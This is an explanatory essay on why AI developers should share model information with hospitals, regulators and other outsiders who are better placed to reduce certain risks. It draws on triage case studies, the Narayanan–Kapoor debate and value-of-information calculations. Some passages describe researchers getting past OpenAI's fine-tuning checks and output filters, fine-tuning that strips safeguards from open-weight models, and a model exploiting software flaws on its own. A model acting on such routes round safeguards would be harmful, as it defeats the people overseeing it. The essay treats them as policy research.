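# Why outside parties need transparency about AI models when developers are poorly placed to mitigate the risks

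## What is the argument, and who are the parties to it?

Transparency about an AI model means that the company that trains it tells outsiders, publicly or in confidence, what the model can do, how it performed in tests, how customers use it and where it has failed. People defend this practice on several grounds, such as public trust and the accountability of large companies. A more practical argument is that the company can do little about some of the model's risks, because the harm depends on how a hospital, a bank or a criminal uses it. Others then have to do part of the work of reducing those risks, and they need information that the company holds.

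For example, in April 2026 Vanderbilt Health, a health system in Nashville, began offering patients at one clinic an AI assistant in its patient portal that helps them write to their doctors. The assistant asks a few follow-up questions, such as about a new symptom or a medication, and then drafts a fuller message for the patient to check. The assistant uses an OpenAI language model, which Vanderbilt accesses through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI keeps none of the patients' information. Along with each question, the hospital's software sends the model Vanderbilt's triage protocols and national nursing guidelines, so that it asks roughly what a Vanderbilt nurse would ask.

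OpenAI knows how it trained the model and what went wrong in testing, but not what a patient left out of a message or whether a nurse called back in time. Vanderbilt can find those things out, and its staff are tracking how patients use the tool and whether they get answers sooner. But Vanderbilt received the model already trained, so if it tends to skip over certain symptoms, the hospital will learn of it from OpenAI, its own testing, or a patient who has been harmed.

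### The parties

OpenAI is the *developer* in this case, meaning the organisation that trains a foundation model (a multi-purpose model that other products run on) and decides how to release it. A *downstream developer* adapts someone else's foundation model or builds it into a product. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work. In Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a foundation model is a "general-purpose AI model", its developer is a "provider", and a company that integrates it into a system is a "downstream provider". A deployer under the Act is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so a patient who asks ChatGPT about a rash at home is not a deployer.

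Vanderbilt is both downstream developer and deployer, but at Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut two organisations split these roles. *Hospitals roll out chatbots* (Palmer, 2026) describes PatientGPT, a chatbot that K Health built and Hartford offers to its patients. K Health decides how the product behaves. For example, the chatbot switches to questions from fixed clinical flowcharts when patients describe their symptoms, and it ends the chat once it has sent someone to emergency care. Hartford decides who may use the chatbot and who monitors it. Its clinicians review about 20 random conversations a day, and a second AI system reviews every conversation. A deployer also controls the scale of use. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its sites, after a pilot in which the share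 of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds.

The remaining parties neither build the system nor run it. A *regulator* can demand documents, set conditions on sale or use, and order a product off the market. An *auditor* usually lacks these powers, but can examine a developer's claims and tell others whether they are accurate. *Defenders of shared systems* maintain things many people rely on, such as widely used software or a payment network, and can repair a weakness before an attacker reaches it. An *affected person* is anyone the system may harm, often someone with no contract with the developer. Vanderbilt's patients can decline the assistant's questions or send their own wording unchanged. They could also report a bad answer, if they have been given a way to. Laurah Turner, a medical educator at the University of Cincinnati, asked Palmer whether Hartford's patients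 had a way to report one. Every party listed except the developer is an *external stakeholder*.

### From a model to a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks a harm into five steps, which helps show who can act when. In *development*, someone creates an AI capability. In *diffusion*, it becomes available to users. *Use* is when somebody operates the system in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. *Initial harm* is the first harmful event that results, and *impact* is the further damage that follows.

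Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to automate writing such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). One message works, and the criminal gets into the company's confidential files (initial harm). The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people die as a result (impact).

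People can intervene before each step. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two points capability-modifying, since they change which capabilities exist or who gets them. Measures at the other three points are *adaptation*, which reduces the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

| Before which step | Who acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
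| Development | The developer | Leave a dangerous capability out; train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The developer | Release the model in stages; offer it only through the developer's own servers; cut off customers who break the terms |
| Use (*avoidance*) | Likely targets, legislators, courts | Make staff names and contact details harder to find; make punishment a credible threat |
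| Initial harm (*defence*) | The targeted company | Train staff to recognise phishing; install warning tools; let very few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval |
| Impact (*remedy*) | The targeted company, governments | Plant false documents among the real ones; give staff with specialist knowledge less reason to work for the foreign buyer |

A regulator can pressure the developer to act at the first two points, but only the developer can carry out the measures. The developer has very little influence over the last three. For example, OpenAI cannot decide who may open files at an arms manufacturer, and it would be strange to give it that power.

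The same steps apply to an accident, such as if Vanderbilt's assistant drafted a message that left out the one symptom a nurse would have acted on. The conversation is the use, the misleading message in the nurse's inbox is the initial harm, and the late treatment is the impact. Vanderbilt uses avoidance when it bars the tool from giving medical advice, and defence when it has patients read the draft before they send it. A remedy would be a way to identify and call back the patient whose message looked harmless.

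How a developer releases a model affects which steps it can take and which fall to others. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can sometimes spot a phishing campaign and close the account. It loses that option when it makes the model *open-weight* by publishing the trained parameters, because anyone can then run and alter the model. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, entirely inside its own network. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with the model, and Alibaba had no part in supervising them.

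Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to work on the model itself, and how much of safety is a property of the model is still debated. In their framework, useful information comes from four sources: facts available before training, such as the planned computing power and the make-up of the datasets; tests before release; records of where and how people use the system; and incident reports. The developer starts out with most of the pre-training facts and test results. Deployers and users often see the usage records and incident reports before the developer does, so one hospital may depend on the developer to learn what happened at another.

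### Transparency, explainability and access

Transparency concerns what a developer knows about its model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, names the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. *Explainability*, which is easily confused with transparency, concerns why a model gave a particular output. The report explains that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, because what a model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. The developer understands this no better than its customers do. OpenAI could warn Vanderbilt that a model had missed urgent symptoms in testing without knowing why it missed them.

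*Access* is the ability to test the model oneself, which can reveal facts that no one has disclosed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 different conditions. In true emergencies, the tool recommended too little urgency 52% of the time. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within a day or two. When a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms, the tool's advice on borderline cases shifted markedly, mostly towards less urgent care. These figures do not apply to Vanderbilt's assistant, which is a different product, but a hospital whose patients often write with a spouse beside them would want to know whether its own model has the same weakness.

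Outside testing has limits too. Testers find failures only in the cases they think to try, and Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a classification of safety measures, accordingly has separate entries for documentation, risk disclosure, access for vetted outsiders, and users' right to ask for explanations and seek redress.

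Much public disclosure takes the form of a *system card*, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as a description of an AI system's properties and risk profile. An honest description can still lack the details a reader needs to interpret it. Hartford's testers, who tried to make PatientGPT fail, published a failure rate of 8.5% in high-risk scenarios, but their study did not specify the scenarios. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies clinical reasoning, told Palmer that such a rate is not abnormal for this kind of test but is hard to interpret without knowing which scenarios the testers used.

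### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. For some risks, the developer is not the party best placed to reduce them.
2. Some party outside the developer can reduce them.
3. To do so, that party needs facts that the developer holds.
4. Given those facts, the party would use them.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost of disclosure.

It follows that the developer should give those facts to that party. This conclusion is narrower than a call for general openness because it concerns particular facts, a particular recipient and a particular risk. A confidential briefing may satisfy it as well as a public report would. The first premise can hold even when the developer is able to reduce the risk somewhat, as long as the other party could achieve some of the reduction with fewer resources, or is the only one that could achieve it.

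The argument applies to a given risk only if all five premises hold. The first two are in doubt where the harm is very large or very fast. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which questions a panel of experts in repeated rounds. Its 272 participants gave primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. The paper's discussion adds that deployers and end users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. This is a much stronger objection to relying on a deployer such as a hospital than to informing a regulator, since the experts counted regulators among the responsible parties. The discussion also concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough on its own.

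The third premise comes closest to existing law. *Recital 101*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, bases its case for disclosure on downstream providers' need for "a good understanding of the models and their capabilities", both to build their products and to meet their own legal duties. One example of useful information is a change log, which records what differs between one version of a model and the next. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies' disclosures, found that Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not disclose how they number and track versions, which can leave downstream developers unsure whether they are using the right one. But the premise fails where outsiders could discover the information through their own testing, and also where nobody has it, including the developer.

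People can know about a danger for a long time and do little about it. Bernardi and colleagues recall that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They give three reasons the same could happen with AI: the knowledge may not reach everyone who has to act, institutions may lack the money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate.

The fifth premise depends on who else can read what developers disclose. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail helps both the people who repair them and the people who want to get past them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this tension the transparency-security trade-off. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which deals with the models that companies use in-house, suggests that developers can avoid most of the risks of disclosure by publishing only high-level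 summaries and sharing sensitive details with trusted third parties. This is a form of *tiered disclosure*, in which different audiences get different amounts of detail. It reduces the risk but can also reduce the benefit. A hospital that isn't one of the trusted third parties gets only the summary, which may not mention the symptom that keeps being dropped from its patients' messages.

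## Which AI risks are developers poorly placed to mitigate?

The argument's first premise is that developers are not best placed to act on some risks. A developer may lack the context to tell a harmful use from a harmless one. It may have lost control of the model, have no authority over the institution where the harm happens, or have too little incentive to act. Several of these problems often apply to the same risk, but they call for different remedies. A developer that lacks context may welcome outside help, while one that lacks incentive may do nothing until a regulator forces it to act.

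### Context, control, authority and incentive

An email telling an engineer that a project deadline has moved, with the new schedule attached, could be ordinary office correspondence or phishing. Which one it is depends on the contents of the attachment, which the model that wrote the email is not given.

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on how hard it can push. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Some engineering standards allow a manufacturer to analyse a component without knowing where it will be used.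 One of the three researchers advised on such an analysis for a flat electric motor for cars, and they report that it was harder than analysing a finished design. The analysis has to cover cars with a motor on every wheel, cars with one on the back axle and one on each front wheel, and cars with motors only at the rear, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

A developer loses control most completely when it publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that released weights can't be recalled, because anyone can copy and redistribute them. Users can also remove the safeguards by *fine-tuning*, or further training the model on a small set of new data. Licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work. The EU's Code of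 Practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that monitoring misuse after release is difficult. For open-weight models it therefore encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, so information partly replaces control. The developer chooses to give up that control, though. Before release, Alibaba was very well placed to decide whether to publish the weights of the Qwen model that the European hospital runs.

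Sometimes the best way to prevent a harm is to change how an institution works, which the AI developer doesn't control. A school worried about AI-written essays can move the assessment into a supervised exam, and a bank that releases money because a caller sounds like the customer can start calling back on the number it has on file. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put job losses among these risks, since a call centre, not the chatbot's developer, decides whether to dismiss or retrain its staff. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that technical measures alone cannot address mass surveillance or the strengthening of authoritarian governments.

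A developer may also have little incentive to reduce a risk, even when it can. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a collective-action problem. A company that restricts a dangerous capability, or spends heavily on protecting its weights from theft, bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while society at large gets the safety benefit. Telling a hospital about such a risk doesn't change the company's incentives, but a regulator that can impose the same measure on every competitor might change them.

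### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument on the problem of context. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, are mainly concerned with misuse, and their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on what someone does with it. The same persuasive email can serve a marketing campaign or a fraud.
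2. A person with bad intentions can keep the incriminating part to themselves. The fraudster asks only for the email and adds the malicious link later.
3. The model therefore lacks the information it would need to tell the two requests apart.
4. It must either answer both, and help the fraudster, or refuse both, and turn away the marketer.
5. So the main defences against misuse have to sit where attackers use the output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

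Better training does not solve this problem. A developer may be able to fix a *jailbreak*, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, but the fraudster in this example hasn't broken any safeguard. Neither has a propagandist who asks for accurate summaries of news stories and then adds a misleading frame. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood would therefore be useful to such a propagandist.

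Refusing everyone does more harm when there are more honest users. Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a business email comes from a fraudster. Refusing all 10,000 requests is worthwhile only if stopping the fraudster prevents more harm than the other 9,999 emails would do good. The fraudster could write the email without help, so refusal might prevent very little harm.

The exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor grant follow the same reasoning. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so refusing to generate them does not hinder any honest user. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted material in the same class. Their list originally included intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured has agreed. They corrected the essay, but noted that many developers refuse all nudity anyway and that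 this is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would not be.

They also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they exclude over-reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. The argument therefore does not settle who should deal with symptoms that go missing from a patient's message.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but this does not fully support the first premise, because the model's developer may still be able to limit misuse. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can review an account's whole history. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model, because an account may have made hundreds of requests and an analyst can use an attack that has already happened as evidence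 of intent. For example, several hundred emails about a deadline to the staff of one arms manufacturer look suspicious, even if each email looks innocent on its own. They wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how well such monitoring worked in practice because developers disclosed so little about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have an incentive to avoid some kinds of *red teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. If the testers get the model to produce dangerous information, the company can correct the model and avoid bad press. But if they find that the model, with every safeguard working, can help run a hacking campaign from choosing the victims to hiding the traces, the company can't prevent that use. It would then be knowingly releasing a tool for attackers, so it is better off not finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead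 this kind of testing. As an example of the problem, they cite a study in which OpenAI compared its model with the internet as a source of information on biological threats. OpenAI did not test whether the model helps people get the laboratory, reagents and equipment that a real attacker would also need.

The essay's low rating of one risk in 2024 is no guide to current models. It rated the *marginal risk* of open models for automatically finding software flaws as low, meaning that such models added little to what attackers could already do. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, including every major operating system and web browser. The model could also turn flaws into working attacks with no human help after the first prompt, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude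 Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026). Mythos Preview did not have open weights, and Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of defenders. But Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

Anthropic is also a counterexample to the claim that developers have an incentive not to look for dangerous uses of their models. It looked for such uses, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published findings in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* on the day the company announced the model. Anthropic could withhold general release and let defenders use the model first, an option the argument leaves out. A company prepared to do that has less to lose from finding dangerous uses. However, one company's choice is weak evidence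 about its competitors, and any developer that has already decided to sell its model still has an incentive not to look.

### O'Keefe's reply

In May 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that the essay makes important points but also some incorrect ones. He writes that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the product or the setting where people use it. In his view, choosing between them takes skill, and blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that red teaming and training models to refuse are not useless, so the disagreement is over how often it makes sense to intervene in the model.

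If a model that gives medical advice tends to underrate emergencies, as ChatGPT Health did in the triage study, its developer can correct it once for every customer. Otherwise each hospital has to find the fault and write its own workaround, which a small clinic probably won't do. Fixing the model centrally takes less work, but the developer still can't check whether the correction works on a particular hospital's patients.

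The case of the software flaws partly supports O'Keefe. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview with a single decision, and no combination of outsiders could have achieved the same effect as quickly. But the flaws still had to be repaired by the organisations that maintain the software. One of these, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing the model. According to Anthropic, this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with an older model. The restriction gave maintainers time to make repairs, but only until somebody else had an equally capable model.

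It is less clear whether developers are poorly placed to mitigate biological risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so developers could rule out any help only by making a model refuse all bioengineering requests. They added that the information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the real obstacle, but this was a judgement about the models of 2024. The following year, Özcan and colleagues reported broad agreement that future models would probably give significant help to motivated users of average expertise, including with new pathogens.

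Developers have tools other than refusal. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts them into three layers. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, alter the trained model to remove a capability, or filter the finished system's inputs and outputs. Each layer fails in characteristic ways when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. It lists two unsolved problems: the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes, and a model can assemble a forbidden capability from permitted parts. O'Keefe is right that much can be done centrally about biological risk, but the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described remains.

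### What 272 experts thought

The Delphi study of June 2026 most directly challenges the first premise. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. After each round, the experts saw the others' ratings and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. Nine of the experts worked at leading AI companies.

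For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines responsibility by three elements:

- *Obligation* is how far the actor should take the lead in addressing the risk.
- *Capability* is how far it has the specialised skills and resources to do so.
- *Causal influence* is how far it causes or contributes to the resulting harm.

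Governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI both received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Affected stakeholders, the people indirectly affected by AI decisions, received 2 to 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

Experts who rated developers highly argued that prevention works best early and in one place. Developers choose a model's design and default settings, which shape everything built on it. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, arguing that individuals are responsible for the misinformation they share but the platform is the best place to intervene. Another wrote that the people affected lack the agency and leverage to reduce the risk, and that holding them responsible misplaces accountability.

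Some experts disagreed, often for reasons similar to the four above. One with experience at a deployer argued that the deployer should rank first on privacy, because it decides which data to send to the model, how long to keep the logs and who may read them. Another argued that security weaknesses lie in the whole system rather than in the model. A third thought that colleagues were confusing making a model with running a product. Companies such as OpenAI and Google can protect vulnerable users by limiting access to their own products, but doing so purely as model developers is much harder. On unreliable performance, one expert held the deployer primarily responsible for matching a system to its use, but raised the developer's rating because developers should tell deployers clearly what a model can and can't do, "which they do not do".

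These ratings count heavily against using the first premise as a reason for developers to do less, and the study's researchers conclude that other actors should add layers of defence without replacing the developer's. The ratings do not refute the premise, because being responsible for a risk is different from being able to reduce it alone. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate who could act from who should, and they did not ask which measures would work. For example, an expert could give OpenAI a 5 for fraud and still think that only banks can change how they approve transfers.

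The study contains some evidence that developers are poorly placed to mitigate certain risks. Even assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, the experts gave an 11% chance that AI-driven inequality and unemployment would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as losses above $100 billion. They gave the same figure for the concentration of power. The study attributes much of the persistence of these risks to market structure and the distribution of benefits, which are matters for competition policy and labour protection and cannot be fixed by technical safeguards in a model. Since developers scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, they presumably scored that highly on at least some risks that they have no technical means of resolving, though who should pay for the harm is a separate legal question.

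### Changes made downstream

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that downstream developers can weaken a model's safeguards or increase its capabilities, even by accident. The model people use may therefore differ from the one its original developer tested, but the case for central action assumes they are the same.

A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own past correspondence so that its drafts sound more like the hospital's staff. Although nothing in this data is dangerous, research that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' safety training, both in open models and in those that customers access through the developer's servers. Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss this deterioration. The hospital might check that the new drafts read well and never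 learn that the model had become more likely to answer requests it used to refuse.

Other changes are deliberate. In another experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions. They got past OpenAI's inspection of their training data and its filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Running the model on its own servers gave OpenAI more control than publishing the weights would have, but not enough to stop the researchers.

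Downstream developers can make large, cheap improvements to a model's capabilities. They can teach it to use a search engine, have it generate several solutions and pick the best, or write software that lets it work through a long task as an *agent*. Davidson and colleagues, whose results Williams and colleagues report, measured how much more computing power would have been needed in training to match the improvement from each technique. For most techniques it was more than 5 times as much, and for many more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer may therefore test a model and correctly conclude that it cannot do something dangerous, but a customer may build a version a month later that can.

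No developer could test all the modified versions of its model. The model library Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which permits modification, grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Original and downstream developers each have facts that the other needs, and downstream developers are often no better informed. They may not know how the original developer trained the model, and those who can fine-tune it only through the developer's service can see less clearly what risks they introduce than those who have the weights.

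There is less evidence of actual harm than these experiments suggest. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce". They think this may be because harms are hard to trace to a modification, and because news reports seldom establish whether anyone had altered the model. They expect that regulators will need to require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. They would add duties for downstream developers only where these developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

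### Sorting eight risks

In this section, a risk is developer-led if the developer's own measures can prevent most of the expected harm, outsider-led if other parties' measures can, and shared if neither can prevent much of it alone. For models that developers run on their own servers, eight risks fall into these categories roughly as follows.

| Risk | Who leads | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model generates sexual images of children | Developer | Refusal costs no legitimate user anything |
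| A model acts against the intentions of the people running it | Developer | The behaviour arises in training, which outsiders cannot redo |
| A medical assistant overlooks urgent symptoms | Shared | The developer can correct the model for every hospital; each hospital can see which patients it fails |
| A model finds unknown flaws in widely used software | Shared | The developer can hold back access; the software's maintainers have to make the repairs |
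| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Shared | The developer can remove or block some knowledge; governments and suppliers can restrict materials and laboratories |
| Criminals send phishing emails or imitate a customer's voice | Outsiders: email providers, employers, banks | Each output looks legitimate, and the targets control their own procedures |
| Students hand in AI-written coursework | Outsiders: schools, exam boards | The model cannot tell homework from other writing, and the school sets the assessment |
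| A government uses AI for mass surveillance | Outsiders: legislators, courts | The harm comes from how the state uses its power |

Even when one party leads in mitigating a risk, others can usually help. A developer can close a phisher's account or decline to sell to a surveillance agency. Outside parties can also help with risks that developers lead on. One of the Delphi experts argued that governments and other governance bodies are among the main parties responsible for preventing models from acting against human intentions, because only they can efficiently defuse the race between companies.

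Developers are less able to mitigate several of these risks when a model's weights are open. Refusal is an excellent safeguard against sexual images of children while the developer runs the model, but a user who has the weights can train it away, leaving police and legislators to deal with the problem. The UK government has proposed making it an offence to optimise an AI model for producing such images. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight medical model likewise takes on most of the testing itself. If a model as capable as Mythos Preview is released with open weights, no developer will be able to restrict access to it, and the maintainers of browsers and operating systems will have to prepare in the time it takes attackers to download it.

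## When does information from a developer help someone else reduce a risk?

A developer that is poorly placed to act on a risk may still have information that would help someone else do so. How much it helps depends on what the other party would do differently after learning it. Decision theorists call this benefit the *value of information* and define it as the expected loss from the best choice someone can make without the information, minus the expected loss when the choice can depend on it. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health* concludes that information has value only if it changes a decision.

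### A worked example

In symbols, the definition is:

*V* = minₐ E[*C*(*a*, θ)] − E[ minₐ E[*C*(*a*, θ) | *s*] ]

*V* is the value of the information, *a* is an action the decision-maker could take, and θ (theta) is the fact they don't know. *C*(*a*, θ) is the cost of taking that action when the fact is θ. E is the expected value, the average of the possible costs weighted by their probabilities, and minₐ is the lowest figure that any available action achieves. The signal *s* is what the developer reports, and the vertical bar means "given". The left-hand term is the lowest expected cost the decision-maker can achieve without the report. The right-hand term is the expected cost if they choose the best action after hearing the report, averaged over all the reports they might hear. *Value of Information*, an article on statistical methods, likewise treats the best decision as the one with the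 lowest expected loss.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to pick out urgent messages from patients. The hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that the model misses 20 of every 1,000 urgent messages (the good case) and a 30% chance that it misses 100 (the bad case). Each miss costs 1 unit. The hospital can pay a nurse to reread all the messages, which costs 50 units per 1,000 urgent ones and catches every miss. These figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

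| What the hospital does | Cost in the good case | Cost in the bad case | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses a second reader | 20 | 100 | 44 |
| Always uses a second reader | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Knows which case it is in, and uses a reader only in the bad one | 20 | 50 | 29 |
| Uses a reader only if the developer sends an imperfect warning | 23 | 60 | 34.1 |

Without information, the hospital skips the reader and expects to lose 44 units. If the developer tells it the true miss rate, its expected loss falls to 29 units, so the information is worth 15 units. This is the *value of perfect information*, and no other report about the miss rate can be worth more.

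A real developer's tests might be less conclusive. Suppose it sends a warning 80% of the time in the bad case and 10% of the time in the good case. A correct warning saves the hospital 50 units, because it pays 50 to avoid 100 misses. A false alarm wastes 30, because it pays 50 to avoid only 20. The chance of a correct warning is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and that of a false alarm is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The warning is therefore worth 0.24 × 50 − 0.07 × 30 = 9.9 units, about two-thirds of the value of perfect information.

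The hospital is right to follow this warning, which raises the probability of the bad case from 30% to 77%. At that probability, it would expect about 82 misses if it did nothing. But if the developer were more cautious and also sent the warning in 60% of good cases, a warning would raise the probability of the bad case only to 36%. The hospital would then expect about 49 misses, slightly fewer than the 50 units the reader costs, so it would ignore the warning. A developer that warns about everything to protect itself from lawsuits can therefore leave its customers no better off than if it had said nothing.

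The value of the information also depends on the price of the second reader. At 10 units, the hospital would pay for one whatever the developer reported, and at 120 it never would, so the information is worthless in both cases. At 30 units, the hospital would pay for a second reader without the information, so it would benefit only from learning that the model is in the good case, because it could then save the money. If no second reader is available at any price and the hospital has no other way to respond, it loses 44 units on average whether or not it knows the miss rate.

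### Six conditions

The example makes the argument's five premises more precise, as six conditions for when a developer's information helps an outsider reduce a risk:

1. The outsider has an action available. A hospital that can't find a second reader may still be able to stop using the model for chest pain, say, or switch it off, but it needs some option of this kind.
2. The right action depends on a fact the developer holds. If the reader is so cheap that the hospital should use one anyway, the miss rate makes no difference.
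3. The outsider cannot cheaply find out the fact alone. If the hospital could establish the miss rate with a test costing 5 units, it would be willing to pay at most 5 units for the developer's figure, even though knowing it is worth 15.
4. The information arrives in time, in a form the outsider can use, and from a source it believes. A report that comes after half the messages have gone through is worth about half as much. A reassuring report from a developer that would send the same one in either case is worth nothing.
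5. The information helps defenders more than attackers. The formula counts only the hospital's costs, so any harm done by other readers has to come off the total.
6. The developer could not do the job better itself. If it can retrain the model to miss only 20 messages in either case, the expected cost falls to 20, compared with 29 when it merely discloses the problem.

If any of the first four conditions fails completely, the information is worthless to the hospital. Information that helps attackers may still be worth a lot to the hospital, but publishing it may do more harm than good. Information about a fault the developer could fix may also be worth a lot, especially as a warning while the developer works on the repair, but there may be a better remedy than publishing it. Before hearing from the developer, a hospital would struggle to estimate the probability of the bad case, but it can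 usually tell whether it has a second reader and whether it could run the test itself.

### What happened in other fields

Governments have required companies to disclose risks to investors and consumers for decades. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 such policies, eight of them closely. They found that people seldom go out of their way to use new information. It affects what people do when it helps with a goal they already have, they can understand it, and it reaches them when and where they normally decide. Based on the research then available, they rated three of the eight policies as highly effective: company financial reports, data on mortgage lending, and the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants put in their windows. They rated nutrition labels, reports of toxic pollution and warnings about workplace chemicals as moderately effective, and surgical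 report cards and advance notice of factory closures as ineffective.

Most of these policies depend on more steps than the triage example does. Diners have to read a grade and go elsewhere, and the restaurant has to notice that it is losing customers and work out why before it cleans the kitchen. Any of these steps can fail. A hospital that hires a second reader reduces the harm directly, even if the developer never responds. But a hospital may need months to change how its nurses work, while a restaurant owner can clean a kitchen in an afternoon.

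The restaurant grades are the most famous success, but part of the evidence for them is weak. After Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so admissions there were already falling. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, they found the same apparent effect.

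Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They acknowledged that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the counties that shared the outbreak are the better comparison, and illness in Los Angeles did not clearly fall relative to them. By then, nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grading since the original study. Officials or commentators had cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

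Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on how customers respond to inspection scores, and there is other evidence that customers do respond. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second. A well-placed disclosure can therefore change what people do, but it is much less clear that this best-known success made anyone healthier.

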